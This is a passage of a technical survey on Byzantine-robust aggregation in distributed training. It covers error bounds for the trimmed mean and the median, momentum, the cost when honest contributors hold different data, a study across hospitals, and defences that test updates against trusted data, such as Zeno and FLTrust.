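The trimmed mean attains this order of error. If the server trims at least f values from each end, any Byzantine value that survives lies between two honest values. Honest values typically lie within about 1/√m of the truth, so a surviving Byzantine value is wrong by at most about that much. At most f of the n contributors are Byzantine, so together they shift the average by about α/√m. The most extreme of many honest values lies somewhat further out, which adds a logarithmic factor. Earlier proofs for the median often showed only that the pool would be as accurate as one honest contributor, which gives contributors no reason to pool.

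If the server trims a share β from each end, with β at least as large as α, the guaranteed fault term is β/√m. Setting β to 10 percent when only 1 percent of contributors are faulty therefore makes this term ten times as large as necessary. The trimmed mean's guarantee also requires extreme gradients to be very rare.

The median works without an estimate of α and tolerates more extreme gradients, but lopsided noise adds a term of order 1/m to its error. If the data points follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, which has a long tail on one side, each contributor's average of m points has a median of about 1 − 1/(3m). With m = 100, the median of many contributors' averages is about 0.0033 too low. That is small next to the median's sampling error of 0.0125 in a pool of 100 contributors. In a pool of 10,000, the sampling error falls to 0.00125, and most of the error comes from the lopsided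 noise. Yin and colleagues conclude that the median has the best possible order of error only if each contributor holds at least about as many data points as there are contributors.

These guarantees are weak for models with many parameters. The theorem for the median requires n to be several times larger than d, which no pool that trains a large language model can satisfy. The theorem for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but its error bound is proportional to d. The lower bound grows only as √d, and only in the sampling term, so the two bounds depend on α, n and m in the same way but differ widely in their dependence on d.

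Yin and colleagues also tested both rules on handwritten digits. The Byzantine contributors trained on false labels, with every 0 relabelled as 9, every 1 as 8 and so on, which produces gradients of moderate size.

| Model and pool | Mean, no faults | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 faulty | 88.0% | 76.8% | 87.2% | 86.9% |
| Neural network, 1 of 10 faulty | 94.3% | 77.3% | 87.4% | 90.7% |

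In the pool of 40, both rules recovered almost all the accuracy the plain mean had lost. They recovered less with the neural network, where the faulty share was twice as large and each gradient came from only a tenth of the contributor's data. False labels are far from the worst possible attack, so the table does not show how large the fault term can become.

### Why no rule can remove the fault term

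The proof of the lower bound describes two situations that look identical to the server but have different true values. Suppose that 10 percent of contributors are Byzantine, and each honest contributor reports the average of 100 data points, each with a standard deviation of 1. Honest reports then follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. The true value is 0 in one situation and 0.028 in the other.

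The two bell curves overlap almost completely when drawn on the same axes. Each curve rises above the other in one thin sliver, which contains one ninth of the area under that curve.

- When the true value is 0, honest reports follow the left-hand curve, and the Byzantine contributors send values distributed like the right-hand sliver.
- When the true value is 0.028, honest reports follow the right-hand curve, and the Byzantine contributors send values distributed like the left-hand sliver.

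The Byzantine tenth of the reports is one ninth the size of the honest nine tenths, which is exactly enough to fill the gap between the honest curve and the upper outline of the two curves. The combined reports therefore follow that outline in both situations, and any number the server returns is wrong by at least 0.014 in one of them. A larger pool doesn't remove this error, because it only shows the same outline more clearly. Without faults, a pool of 10,000 would have a typical error of 0.001.

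For a general α, again with a standard deviation of 1 per data point, the two true values can be at least 2α/√m apart, which gives the fault term. The proof assumes each contributor is Byzantine with probability α, so the number of faulty contributors varies slightly. Yin and colleagues expect the result to hold for a fixed number too.

### When extra contributors stop helping

Relative to the error of one honest contributor working alone, the pool's error is α + 1/√n, where α is the fraction of contributors that are faulty and n is the total number of contributors. Adding contributors reduces only the second term. The two terms are equal when n = 1/α², which is 100 contributors if 10 percent are faulty, 10,000 if 1 percent are, and a million if 0.1 percent are. At that size the error is twice its floor of α, so adding more contributors can at most halve it.

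| Contributors | None faulty | 0.1% faulty | 1% faulty | 10% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.100 | – | 0.110 | 0.200 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.020 | 0.110 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.011 | 0.101 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.100 |

The table leaves out the constants in the bounds, so the real turning point could be several times higher or lower. It also holds the faulty share fixed as the pool grows. If the number of faulty contributors stays fixed instead, α falls as 1/n, and the fault term shrinks faster than the sampling term. With ten faulty contributors, the fault term is smaller than the sampling term once the pool has more than 100 members.

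More data per contributor still helps, because both terms contain 1/√m. In a pool of 100 contributors with 10 percent faulty, a hundredfold increase in data reduces the error from 0.200 to 0.110 if the data come with new contributors, and to 0.020 if the existing contributors each collect a hundred times as much. Spreading a fixed amount of data over more contributors therefore increases the error. With a million data points and 1 percent of contributors faulty, the fault term is 0.0001 for 100 contributors and 0.001 for 10,000, while the sampling term is 0.001 in both cases.

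The turning point comes much sooner if honest noise has heavy tails. With a bell curve, honest updates almost never lie far from the centre, so Byzantine ones have to stay close to it too. If only the variance of the noise is known, a few honest contributors might send very large values, and Byzantine contributors can imitate them. Karimireddy and colleagues show that the unavoidable error is then of order √α instead of α. Extra contributors stop helping much beyond about 1/α contributors, which is only 10 if 10 percent are faulty, 100 if 1 percent are, and 1,000 if 0.1 percent are. They cite evidence that heavy-tailed gradients are common in deep learning, especially in language tasks. Averaging over many data points makes the tails thinner, so a real pool probably falls between the two estimates.

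### The noise floor in step-by-step training

Large training runs estimate each gradient from a small random sample of data, so the estimate has variance σ². When no contributor is faulty, this noise does little lasting harm because it averages out over many rounds and contributors. Longer training might seem likely to reduce the influence of faulty contributors too.

With most of the rules in use, longer training does not remove the error. This affects every method without memory whose result stays the same when the updates within each round are shuffled, so that the server cannot tell who sent what. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Bulyan and the geometric median are all such methods. For strongly convex losses, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any such method can end with a loss that exceeds the minimum by an amount of order ασ²/μ, however long training runs, where μ is the least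 curvature of the loss. When the curvature is lower, the same error in the gradient moves the parameters further from the minimum.

This proof also relies on two situations that the server cannot tell apart. For example, suppose a model has one parameter x and 1,000 contributors, up to 60 of whom may be Byzantine, and σ and μ are both 1.

In the first situation, every contributor follows the instructions. Each gradient equals x − 10 with a probability of 1 percent and x otherwise, so the true gradient is x − 0.1 and the best parameter is 0.1. In the second, every honest gradient equals x and the best parameter is 0, but about ten Byzantine contributors send x − 10. In both situations, the server receives about ten low gradients and 990 ordinary ones each round. Ignoring the low gradients gives the wrong parameter in the first situation, while counting them gives the wrong one in the second.

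A record of who sent what distinguishes the two situations. After 1,000 rounds in the first, each contributor has sent about ten low gradients. In the second, 60 contributors have sent about 167 each and the others none. Storing only the server's past outputs, as centered clipping does, is not enough because they contain no information about individual contributors.

### How momentum removes the floor

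Momentum, the running average that each contributor sends in place of its latest gradient, uses this history without requiring the server to keep records. Let β (unrelated to the β in trimming) be the share of its previous value that the average keeps each round. Raising β from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the average cover roughly the last 100 rounds instead of the last 10. If the parameters change slowly, this reduces the noise in an honest update from 23 percent to 7 percent of the noise in a single gradient.

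Any fixed β leaves some noise in every round. To remove the floor, the average must cover more rounds in longer runs, with 1 − β shrinking in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. The average might cover 100 rounds in a run of 10,000, and 1,000 in a run of a million. A long average includes gradients computed at old parameters, so the server must also take smaller steps to keep those gradients relevant.

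With these settings, Karimireddy and colleagues proved that the average squared length of the gradient, which is zero at the lowest point of the loss, falls in proportion to

√((σ²/T) · (1/n + α))

The error goes to zero as the number of rounds T grows, even with Byzantine contributors in the pool. They do slow training, because the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is proportional to 1/n + α, where n is the number of contributors and α is the fraction that are faulty. Without faults, doubling the pool halves the number of rounds. With 1 percent faulty, the benefit of adding contributors fades after about 100. A pool of 1,000 with 10 faulty members would need about eleven times as many rounds as a fault-free pool of the same size.

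This ratio again leaves out constants, which can be large. For centered clipping, the proof covers only pools in which at most 10 percent of contributors are faulty, and it multiplies α by 4,000, a figure that Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to optimise. The formula shows how the length of a run grows but cannot predict how long a real run will be.

In their experiments, the rules did much better than this constant suggests. An image classifier was trained with 25 contributors, of whom 5 were Byzantine in most tests and 11 in one. Some attacks hid small, consistent errors within the noise of honest contributions. Momentum generally helped every rule, and centered clipping with momentum came very close to the accuracy of training without attackers.

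### Matching bounds for the noise floor

Karimireddy and colleagues expressed the floor in terms of α, but rules that face the same α can differ greatly in quality. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, related it to the robustness coefficient κ. If all honest contributors draw on the same data, their upper bounds on the average squared gradient are, apart from constants:

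- without momentum, (Δ + σ²)/√T + κσ²
- with momentum, (Δ + (1 + κ)σ²)/√T

Here Δ is the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum at the start. The floor κσ² appears only in the bound without momentum. (When contributors' data really differ, both bounds have a further floor, which momentum cannot remove.)

They also proved that without momentum κσ² is the lowest floor that κ alone can guarantee. Their proof uses the worst rule that a given κ allows, which averages the updates of two honest contributors and subtracts √κ times their standard deviation. Each contributor's noise is +σ or −σ. In half of the rounds the two agree, so the standard deviation is zero and the rule returns their common value. In the other half they disagree, and the rule's output is too low by √κ·σ. On average it is too low by √κ·σ/2, so training settles at a point where the true gradient has that value instead of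 zero.

No practical system would use such a rule, and a real rule with the same κ may do better, but the result shows what a server risks if it relies on κ alone. With 10 Byzantine contributors among 1,000, the known upper bound on κ is 0.06 for the trimmed mean and 4.08 for the median. The guaranteed floor is therefore about 70 times as high for the median as for the trimmed mean.

Some of this accuracy is lost even when nobody attacks. Ruan and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Yang and colleagues about aggregation rules that can tolerate f Byzantine contributors out of n. Even if all n contributors are honest, the worst-case squared error of such a rule is at least f/(n − f) times the spread of their updates. For a server that prepares for 10 faulty contributors among 100, this lower bound is about 0.11 times the spread.

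Ruan and colleagues tested the effect of noise with 17 honest contributors who held similar sets of handwritten digits and computed each gradient from one image. Without momentum, the robust rules did much worse than ordinary averaging, but with it they did about as well. This supports the theory for pools without attackers. In all their tests with Byzantine contributors, the honest contributors held different kinds of data, so those tests cannot show whether momentum removes the whole noise floor under attack.

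### What momentum cannot average away

Momentum cancels the noise from drawing small samples. But a contributor with m data points draws every sample from those points, so its average approaches the gradient for its own data. That gradient differs from the true gradient by an amount of order 1/√m, in much the same direction every round. Byzantine contributors can hide within these differences however long training runs, and the lower bound of Yin and colleagues holds for any number of rounds. Unless contributors keep collecting new data, momentum can at best reduce the error caused by faults to the order of α/√m.

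Byzantine contributors can also limit how well the finished model handles new data. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) measures how much a trained model can change when one data point is replaced. A model that changes little tends to do about as well on new data as on its training data. Without faults, the bound on this change shrinks as the pool's data grow. Byzantine contributors add a term of at least √(f/(n − 2f)), which is 0.35 for 10 faulty contributors among 100 and also for 1,000 among 10,000. A matching lower bound for smallest maximum eigenvalue averaging shows that a better proof could not remove this term for that rule. By the same measure, contributors who run the correct program on poisoned data do less harm than those who can send anything, so the two kinds of attack are not equivalent in every respect.

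## The accuracy lost when honest contributors differ

In most real pools, contributors hold different kinds of data. One hospital may treat mostly elderly patients and another mostly children, and two copies of an AI system may spend months on unrelated jobs. Their honest updates therefore differ, and collecting more data or averaging over more rounds does not remove these differences.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the server cannot tell an honest update based on unusual data from an attack. The server can use past updates to expose attackers when everyone draws on the same data, but this does not help when contributors' data differ, because an honest contributor with unusual data sends unusual updates in every round.

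### Failure with no faulty contributor

When contributors split almost evenly, the median, the geometric median and Krum can return a value far from the mean, even if every contributor is honest. If 51 of 101 honest contributors send +1 and the other 50 send −1, the mean is about 0.01, but all three rules return +1, as they did when a single Byzantine contributor broke the tie.

In training, this error determines whose data the model fits. Let each contributor's loss be half the squared distance between the parameter x and the number it holds. Training with the mean ends near x = 0, where the average loss is 0.5. Training with the median ends at x = 1, where 51 contributors have no loss, the other 50 have a loss of 2, and the average is 0.99. Enlarging the pool to a million contributors with the same near-even split would not reduce the median's average loss.

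Karimireddy and colleagues produced the same failure with handwritten digits. Each digit was about half as common as the one before, as in their test with similar data, but this time they sorted the images by digit and divided them equally among roughly two dozen honest contributors. About half the contributors therefore held only the most common digit, and the seven rarest digits together filled about three contributors' shares. The table gives the finished model's accuracy in percent. The last column shows the effect of first averaging the updates in random pairs (bucketing).

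| Rule | Similar data | Sorted data | Sorted data, bucketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.7 |
| Centered clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 93.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 97.3 |
| Median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 95.6 |

With the last three rules and no bucketing, the model learned only the two or three most common digits. The scores look respectable because the test images had the same imbalance. A model that recognised only the three most common digits would score about 88 percent on this test, but 30 percent on a test with equal numbers of each digit. Larger samples help when contributors hold similar data, but they would not have helped here, because a contributor that has only sevens will send a gradient for sevens however many images it uses.

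Attackers can cause this failure without inventing false updates. In what Karimireddy and colleagues call the mimic attack, all Byzantine contributors copy one honest contributor whose updates are unusual. The researchers tested it with 5 attackers among 25 contributors, on sorted data in which every digit was equally common. The plain mean, which has no defence against attackers, reached 92.7 percent accuracy. All four defences did worse: centered clipping reached 91.5 percent, the geometric median 78.9, the median 64.3 and Krum 37.3.

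### Measuring how much contributors differ

The robustness coefficient κ limits a rule's error relative to the spread of the honest updates, so a guarantee for training also needs a limit on that spread. Many earlier analyses assumed that it never exceeds a fixed value G². *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows that this assumption fails even when fitting a straight line to data. In its example with two contributors, one gradient is x and the other is always 0. The mean gradient is x/2 and the spread is x²/4, which grows without limit as x moves away from 0.

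They use a looser condition, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity, which lets the spread grow with the average gradient. It requires that, for every x,

(1/(n − f)) Σ ‖∇Lᵢ(x) − ∇L(x)‖² ≤ G² + B² · ‖∇L(x)‖²

where ∇Lᵢ is the gradient of contributor i's loss, ∇L is the average of these gradients over the honest contributors, and the sum runs over the same contributors. G² limits the disagreement that remains at the best parameters, where the average gradient is zero. It has to be large if contributors would prefer very different parameters. B² limits how fast the disagreement grows elsewhere. In the example with two contributors, the spread of x²/4 equals the squared mean gradient, so the condition holds with G = 0 and B² = 1.

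B² is also large when few contributors hold the data that matter for a parameter. If a fraction p of the honest contributors send the same gradient for it and the rest send zero, B² must be at least (1 − p)/p. This bound is 1 if half of them have relevant data and 8 if only one in nine does.

### Why the breakdown point falls

When contributors hold similar data, a pool can in principle withstand any number of Byzantine contributors short of half. Allouah and colleagues proved that differences between honest contributors lower this limit. For strongly convex losses, no method can guarantee a finite error unless

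f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

Below that breakdown point, no method can guarantee that the average honest loss ends up closer to its minimum than

(1/(8μ)) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

where μ is the least curvature of the loss. The table applies both results to a pool of 100, with μ and G equal to 1.

| B² | Breakdown point | Most Byzantine contributors tolerable | Least error, f = 5 | Least error, f = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
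| 0 | 1/2 | 49 | 0.0069 | 0.0137 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 33 | 0.0074 | 0.0154 |
| 8 | 1/10 | 9 | 0.0125 | 0.1125 |

The bound depends on n and f only through the Byzantine share, f/n, so the minimum error is the same for 9 Byzantine contributors among 100 as for 900 among 10,000. It also does not depend on how many data points each contributor has, because a children's hospital and a geriatric hospital treat different patients however much data each collects.

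The proof again uses two situations that look the same to the server. In a simplified version with 100 contributors and one parameter x, ten contributors have a loss that is lowest at x = 0, and another ten have an equally steep loss that is lowest at x = z. The other 80 hold data that have no bearing on x. (In the original proof they have a very slight preference for 0.)

- If the ten at z are Byzantine, the best parameter for the honest contributors is 0.
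- If the ten at 0 are Byzantine, the best parameter is z.

Any answer the server returns is wrong by at least z/2 in one of these cases. In both cases, 10 of the 90 honest contributors have relevant data, so B² is 8 and the breakdown point is exactly 10 percent of the pool. Nothing limits z, so the attackers can make the error as large as they like.

With nine Byzantine contributors the attack is weaker. Two groups of nine would leave 82 contributors without relevant data, and B² would be 9.1, above the permitted 8. To stay within the limit, those 82 must have some preference for 0, and G then restricts how far away z can lie. In examples like this one, the breakdown point means that the pool is safe from unlimited error only while the Byzantine contributors are fewer than the honest contributors who hold relevant data.

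Allouah and colleagues also looked for the breakdown point in an experiment. Ten honest contributors each held images of a single digit, and between one and nine Byzantine contributors sent their gradients with the sign reversed. The trimmed mean, Krum, the median and the geometric median, all combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, failed once Byzantine contributors made up more than a quarter of the pool, the breakdown point for B² = 2. These common rules failed well short of one half, though the experiment does not rule out that another method would have survived.

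The proven guarantees for known rules also stop well before the theoretical limit, because they require κB² < 1. With 10 Byzantine contributors among 100, the smallest κ any rule could have is 0.125, which would allow B² up to 8. The best known bounds on κ are 0.84 for the trimmed mean and 5.06 for the median, which allow B² only up to about 1.2 and 0.2, respectively. The rules may still work at larger values of B², but nobody has proved it.

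### The error that further training leaves

With a rule of coefficient κ, the average squared gradient stops falling at a level of order κG²/(1 − κB²). Momentum removes the floor caused by sampling noise, but Ruan and colleagues proved that it cannot remove this one. They also ran a test with 17 honest contributors, who had very different sets of digits, and no attackers. Each contributor computed its updates from 64 images to keep the noise low. The robust rules still did noticeably worse than the mean, and momentum made almost no difference.

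Shi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity*, divide the final error into a Byzantine error, which persists however long training runs, and an optimisation error ε, which shrinks with more computation. For B = 0, they prove lower limits on both. The Byzantine error, measured by the gradient's length, is at least of order √κ·G. For losses that need not be convex, the number of gradients each contributor must compute grows roughly as (κ + 1/n)·σ²/ε⁴ when noise dominates. Halving ε can therefore take sixteen times the work, and a larger pool reduces only the 1/n part. Their training methods reach these limits for such losses, apart from logarithmic factors, so a better optimiser cannot lower the Byzantine error any further.

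The floor disappears when G = 0, meaning that one set of parameters suits every honest contributor. Karimireddy and colleagues argue that very large models come close to this because they have enough parameters to fit everybody's data at once. Honest gradients then all shrink towards zero during training, and an attacker's update becomes easier to recognise. In their experiments, B² also fell as they widened the network. Their guarantee still requires B² to be small relative to 1/α, so a large model can remove the floor without making the pool safe from a large Byzantine share. No model can fit everyone's data if the data conflict, for example because two hospitals label the same kind of scan differently.

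### The cost to a small group of hospitals

Most experiments with robust rules divide a standard image collection among artificial contributors. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) instead used data that hospitals had collected separately. The training data covered 486 heart patients at four hospitals, 866 breast cancer patients in six regions, and 18,597 images of skin lesions from six centres. Malkani tested the mean and seven robust rules in 54,214 training runs, most of them repeated with 20 random seeds. Each hospital and each pair of hospitals took a turn as the attacker.

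Every attack had a leave-out control, a run without the attacking hospital in which the others processed exactly the same batches of data. The drop from the honest pool to the control measures the effect of losing that hospital's data. Any further drop from the control to the attacked pool measures the damage done by the attack.

Small pools rule out several defences. With four hospitals and one possible attacker, the trimmed mean is identical to the median, and the versions of Krum and Multi-Krum that Malkani used have too few neighbours to compare. Bulyan needs seven contributors, so it could not run on any of the three datasets.

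The next table shows how much performance the remaining rules lost when the server guarded against one attacker but every hospital was honest and had equal weight. The heart score is the percentage of patients classified correctly. The breast cancer score is the percentage of patient pairs the model ranked in the correct order of survival. The skin score is accuracy averaged across lesion types, so rare types count as much as common ones.

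| Rule | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Centered clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |
| Multi-Krum | – | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 72.8 | 80.5 | 46.5 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Krum | – | 69.0 | 23.2 |

Centered clipping lost almost no accuracy, the two medians lost two to five points on the larger datasets, and Krum lost 13 and 26 points. On the heart data, most of the robust rules were more accurate than the mean, probably because the mean gave a quarter of the weight to a Swiss hospital with only 30 patients and the robust rules reduced that weight.

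Malkani trained only linear models, using features from a fixed image network for the skin lesions. The breast cancer test data contained only 32 deaths. Differences of many points between rules are more reliable than small ones.

### Which hospitals bore the cost

The median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median and centered clipping all gave the least influence to hospitals whose updates were far from the others, whatever their size. In the heart data, this was the smallest hospital, the Swiss one, which had between 49 and 66 percent of an equal share of influence. In the skin data, it was the largest centre, which held 53.4 percent of the images but had only 48 percent of an equal share under the median and 43 percent under the geometric median. The smallest skin centre, with 1.9 percent of the images, had about 1.6 times an equal share. Under the geometric median, results for that centre's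 patients improved from 76.6 to 91.3 percent, while the score for the whole pool fell by more than five points.

Rules that select whole updates can exclude an honest hospital altogether. Multi-Krum almost never used the updates of one skin centre, which held nearly a tenth of the images. On the breast cancer data, Krum chose the update from Canada, the smallest region, with 40 patients, 4.4 times as often as an even rotation would have.

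Weighting each hospital by its share of the data raised the mean's score by 3.4 points on the heart data, 0.6 on breast cancer and 5.2 on skin lesions. But a weighted median returns the update of any hospital that holds more than half of the weight, so on the skin data the largest centre alone determined the model. At one of the other five centres, accuracy fell from 74.3 percent with the weighted mean to 43.1 percent with the weighted median. Those five would have lost at most 0.7 points by leaving the pool.

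Weighting also changes what an attacker can do. The table gives the points lost when the largest hospital attacks, split using the leave-out controls.

| Rule | Heart, lost data | Heart, attack | Skin, lost data | Skin, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.2 | 7.2 | 10.6 | 8.5 |
| Median | 19.1 | −0.3 | 7.5 | 3.8 |
| Centered clipping | 19.0 | 1.2 | 10.4 | 2.9 |
| Weighted mean | 1.9 | 15.7 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
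| Weighted median | 4.5 | 4.3 | 11.4 | 25.1 |
| Weighted centered clipping | 3.1 | 11.1 | 15.6 | 16.1 |

With equal weights, the median and centered clipping blocked most of the attack, and most of the remaining drop in accuracy came from the missing data. Without the controls, this drop would have looked like a failure of the defence. When the rules weighted hospitals by how much data they had, the attack itself did far more damage, and the weighted median left the skin model close to random guessing. Malkani recommends using weights only after a rule such as the trimmed mean has removed outliers by count. This approach kept the attack damage on the skin data to 3.0 points.

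The balance between the two losses varies. In the breast cancer data, the largest region held 28.6 percent of the patients. Under centered clipping with equal weights, its absence lowered accuracy by 3.7 points, and its attack lowered it by another 8.7.

The figures for lost data also include some of the accuracy lost to the defence. Losing the largest heart hospital lowered accuracy by 8.2 points with the mean but by 19.1 with the median. The same data were missing in both cases, but the median was used to guard against one attacker among the three remaining hospitals.

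One attack reversed the usual ranking of the rules. The attacker shifted each parameter by one standard deviation of the honest updates, so the shifted values stayed within the normal range of those updates. On the heart data, the honest hospital with the worst results lost 0.3 points under the mean and 9.5 under the median.

### Why rare knowledge is the most exposed

Suppose 10,000 contributors train a model, and the server uses a trimmed mean that guards against 100 faulty contributors by dropping the 100 highest and 100 lowest values for each parameter. Some contributors have met a case that calls for raising one parameter by 1, and everyone else sends 0 for it. If 100 or fewer have met the case, the trimmed mean drops all their values and the model learns nothing from them. If 150 have, 50 of their values remain among the 9,800 averaged, and the parameter rises about a third as much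 as it would under the plain mean. The median stays at 0 until half the contributors have met the case.

No rule with a finite κ can preserve something that only 100 or fewer of these contributors have learned. This follows from the proof of the lower limit on κ.

A larger pool does not help either if the expected share of faults stays the same. If that share is 1 percent, the model misses anything that fewer than 1 percent of contributors have encountered, which is fewer than 10 in a pool of a thousand and fewer than 10,000 in a pool of a million. But once a pool covers the common cases, the reason to add more copies of an AI system is to encounter rarer ones. Patel doubts that the millionth copy would often learn something important that all the others had missed, but if it did, a robust rule would discard what it learned.

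The problem probably gets worse as training goes on. Once the model handles common cases well, most contributors' gradients are close to zero, and only those with cases it still gets wrong send large ones. A server that looks for outliers will then flag the contributors whose data the model has most left to learn from.

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, counted the honest updates that defences rejected in a form of training that enlarges the updates of contributors for whom the model works badly, so that it improves for them. An existing defence, which rejects the longest updates, threw out between 22 and 36 percent of the honest updates with the highest losses, depending on the dataset, and as many as 92 percent under its worst attack. It caught only 61 to 69 percent of the Byzantine updates. The paper's own method, which compares updates with a small set of trusted examples, rejected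 less than 10 percent of the high-loss honest updates on average, but 68 percent under one attack on a model that sorts news articles.

A pool can discard honest contributions with little change in overall accuracy. In one test, Sun and colleagues kept their method set for four Byzantine contributors while reducing the actual number from four to zero. With no Byzantine contributors left, the method still rejected four updates every round, all of them honest. Accuracy hardly changed, but in the worst case the share of honest influence that survived fell from 84 to 61 percent.

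### Remedies and their limits

Bucketing recovered much of the accuracy lost on the sorted digits, but it reduces the share of faulty contributions a rule can tolerate. *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) notes that averaging in pairs can cut a rule's breakdown point from one half to one quarter. Differences between contributors already lower the breakdown point, so a pool with very mixed data may tolerate few faults once bucketing lowers it further.

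Nearest-neighbour mixing has a proven benefit only when the Byzantine share is below κ/(8 + 9κ), which is less than one ninth for every κ. It can help beyond that in practice, but it does little to preserve rare knowledge. In a pool of 100 contributors set up to tolerate ten faults, mixing replaces each update with the average of the 90 nearest to it, including itself. If one honest contributor has encountered something no other contributor has, its update is too far from the others to enter any of their 99 averages, and it makes up only one ninetieth of its own average.

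Centered clipping did best on the sorted digits and in the hospital study because it shortens unusual updates without removing them. Wang and colleagues show that large faults can still bias it, by an amount that grows with the spread of the honest updates. If 10 percent of contributors are Byzantine and all pull in the same direction, the squared error is 0.125 times the spread. No rule can guarantee a smaller error in the worst case, but clipping has this error even against crude, easily identified faults. The alternative from Wang and colleagues ignores every update beyond a certain distance from the current guess, which removes crude faults completely.

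That cut-off loses more rare knowledge than clipping does. Suppose 89 honest contributors send 0, one honest contributor sends 1, and another ten contributors are Byzantine. If the server starts from the correct mean and uses the radius that Wang and colleagues derive, about 0.31, clipping keeps roughly a third of the unusual update's distance from the mean, while the cut-off discards the update.

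Another approach is to give up the single shared model and let each contributor tune a personal copy on its own data, so that the aggregation rule can't discard what the contributor has learned. This may be enough for a hospital with unusual patients, but the other contributors gain nothing from what that hospital learns.

Contributors with similar data can also form groups that each train their own model. An unusual contributor is then no longer an outlier if enough others resemble it. But smaller groups are easier to take over. Ten Byzantine contributors make up 1 percent of a pool of 1,000, but if they all join a group of ten honest contributors by imitating its members, they make up half of that group, and no aggregation rule can protect it.

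## Testing contributions against trusted data

A server with some clean data of its own can test how each update affects the model, without comparing updates with one another. This can work even when most contributors are Byzantine. The coefficient κ does not cover such methods, because they use information from outside the pool. Ruan and colleagues excluded them from their analysis on the grounds that a server often has no clean data.

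### Scoring updates by the change in loss

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, proposed a rule that ranks updates by how much they improve the model on trusted examples:

1. The server waits until all n updates have arrived and then draws a few trusted examples at random, so that no contributor can tailor its update to them.
2. It gives each update u the score ℓ(x) − ℓ(x − γu) − ρ‖u‖², where ℓ is the average loss on these examples, γ is the step size and ρ is a small constant.
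3. It discards the b updates with the lowest scores and averages the rest.

The first two terms of the score measure how much the update lowers the loss. The last term penalises long updates, which do more damage if they are wrong.

Suppose that both parameters in the pool of five are 1 above their best values, and that the trusted loss is half the squared distance from those values, so it starts at 1. With a step size of 0.1, each honest update lowers the loss to between 0.80 and 0.82, while E's update of (−50, 40) raises it to 22.5. With b = 1, Zeno drops E's update and returns (1.0, 1.0). If five more contributors joined and copied E, six of the ten would be Byzantine and the coordinate-wise median would return (−50, 40), but Zeno with b = 6 would still return (1.0, 1.0).

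Xie and colleagues state a guarantee that requires only one honest contributor, provided that b is at least f. Apart from terms that shrink as training continues, the average squared gradient is at most

2σ² · (b − f + 1)(n − f)/(n − b)²

If b equals f, the bound is 2σ²/(n − f), which falls as honest contributors join, whatever the Byzantine share. Guessing too high a value for b makes the bound much larger. With 12 Byzantine contributors among 20, it is 0.25σ² for b = 12 and 5σ² for b = 16.

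*Trial and Trust* (Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, 2025) points out an error in the proof. The server selects the updates that did best on its trusted examples, and the proof then treats the loss on those same examples as an unbiased estimate of the true loss after the step. That estimate is too low on average, because some updates are selected for happening to fit those particular examples. Xie and colleagues had concluded from the proof that one trusted example per round would be enough. The theory does not support this, although one example did work in their test.

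Other experiments tested Zeno on an image classifier, with 20 contributors and four trusted images per round. When 12 contributors sent gradients with the sign reversed, training diverged with the mean, the median and Krum. It did not diverge with Zeno, though it was slower than in a pool without faults. Each round, the server evaluated the model on the four images once for the current parameters and once for each of the 20 updates, a total of 84 single-image evaluations. Krum compares 190 pairs of updates in a pool this size.

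### Comparing directions

Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, use trusted data to produce a reference update:

1. The server computes an update g₀ from its trusted data, just as a contributor would.
2. It gives each contributor's update a trust score equal to the cosine of the angle between that update and g₀. The score is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. The server replaces negative scores with 0.
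3. It rescales every update to the length of g₀.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

Suppose the trusted data in the pool of five are scarce and give a poor reference, (0.8, 1.2). The four honest updates still score between 0.97 and 1.00. E scores 0.09, and rescaling cuts its length from 64 to 1.44. The weighted average is (0.97, 1.02), which is only 0.03 from the honest mean, although the reference is 0.28 away. The method uses the reference only to judge the updates and does not include it in the average.

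Cao and colleagues tested this with 100 contributors who held different mixtures of handwritten digits. Twenty were Byzantine, and the server had 100 trusted images. FLTrust's error rate was 5 percent without an attack and 6 percent under an attack designed against it. An attack designed against the trimmed mean and the median raised the trimmed mean's error rate from 6 to 23 percent and the median's from 6 to 43 percent. Across six datasets, FLTrust withstood its tailored attack until the Byzantine share reached somewhere between 40 percent and a little over 60 percent. *FoggyTrust* (Rassou and Gonzalez, 2026) moves the scoring from the central server to intermediate nodes.

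For strongly convex losses, Cao and colleagues also proved that the error stays bounded for any number of Byzantine contributors if the trusted data and the contributors' data come from the same source. The bound grows with √(d/N), where N is the number of trusted examples, and does not depend on n. A server that trained only on the N trusted examples could reach an error of the same order, so the theorem shows that FLTrust is safe but not that pooling helps.

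### Trust scores that carry over between rounds

Zeno has to be told how many updates to discard. Molodtsov and colleagues' method, Bant, replaces this number with a weight for each contributor:

1. The server computes how much each update would lower the trusted loss, counting any increase as zero.
2. It divides each contributor's reduction by the total to get that contributor's share.
3. It sets each contributor's new weight to a mixture of its previous weight and its current share.
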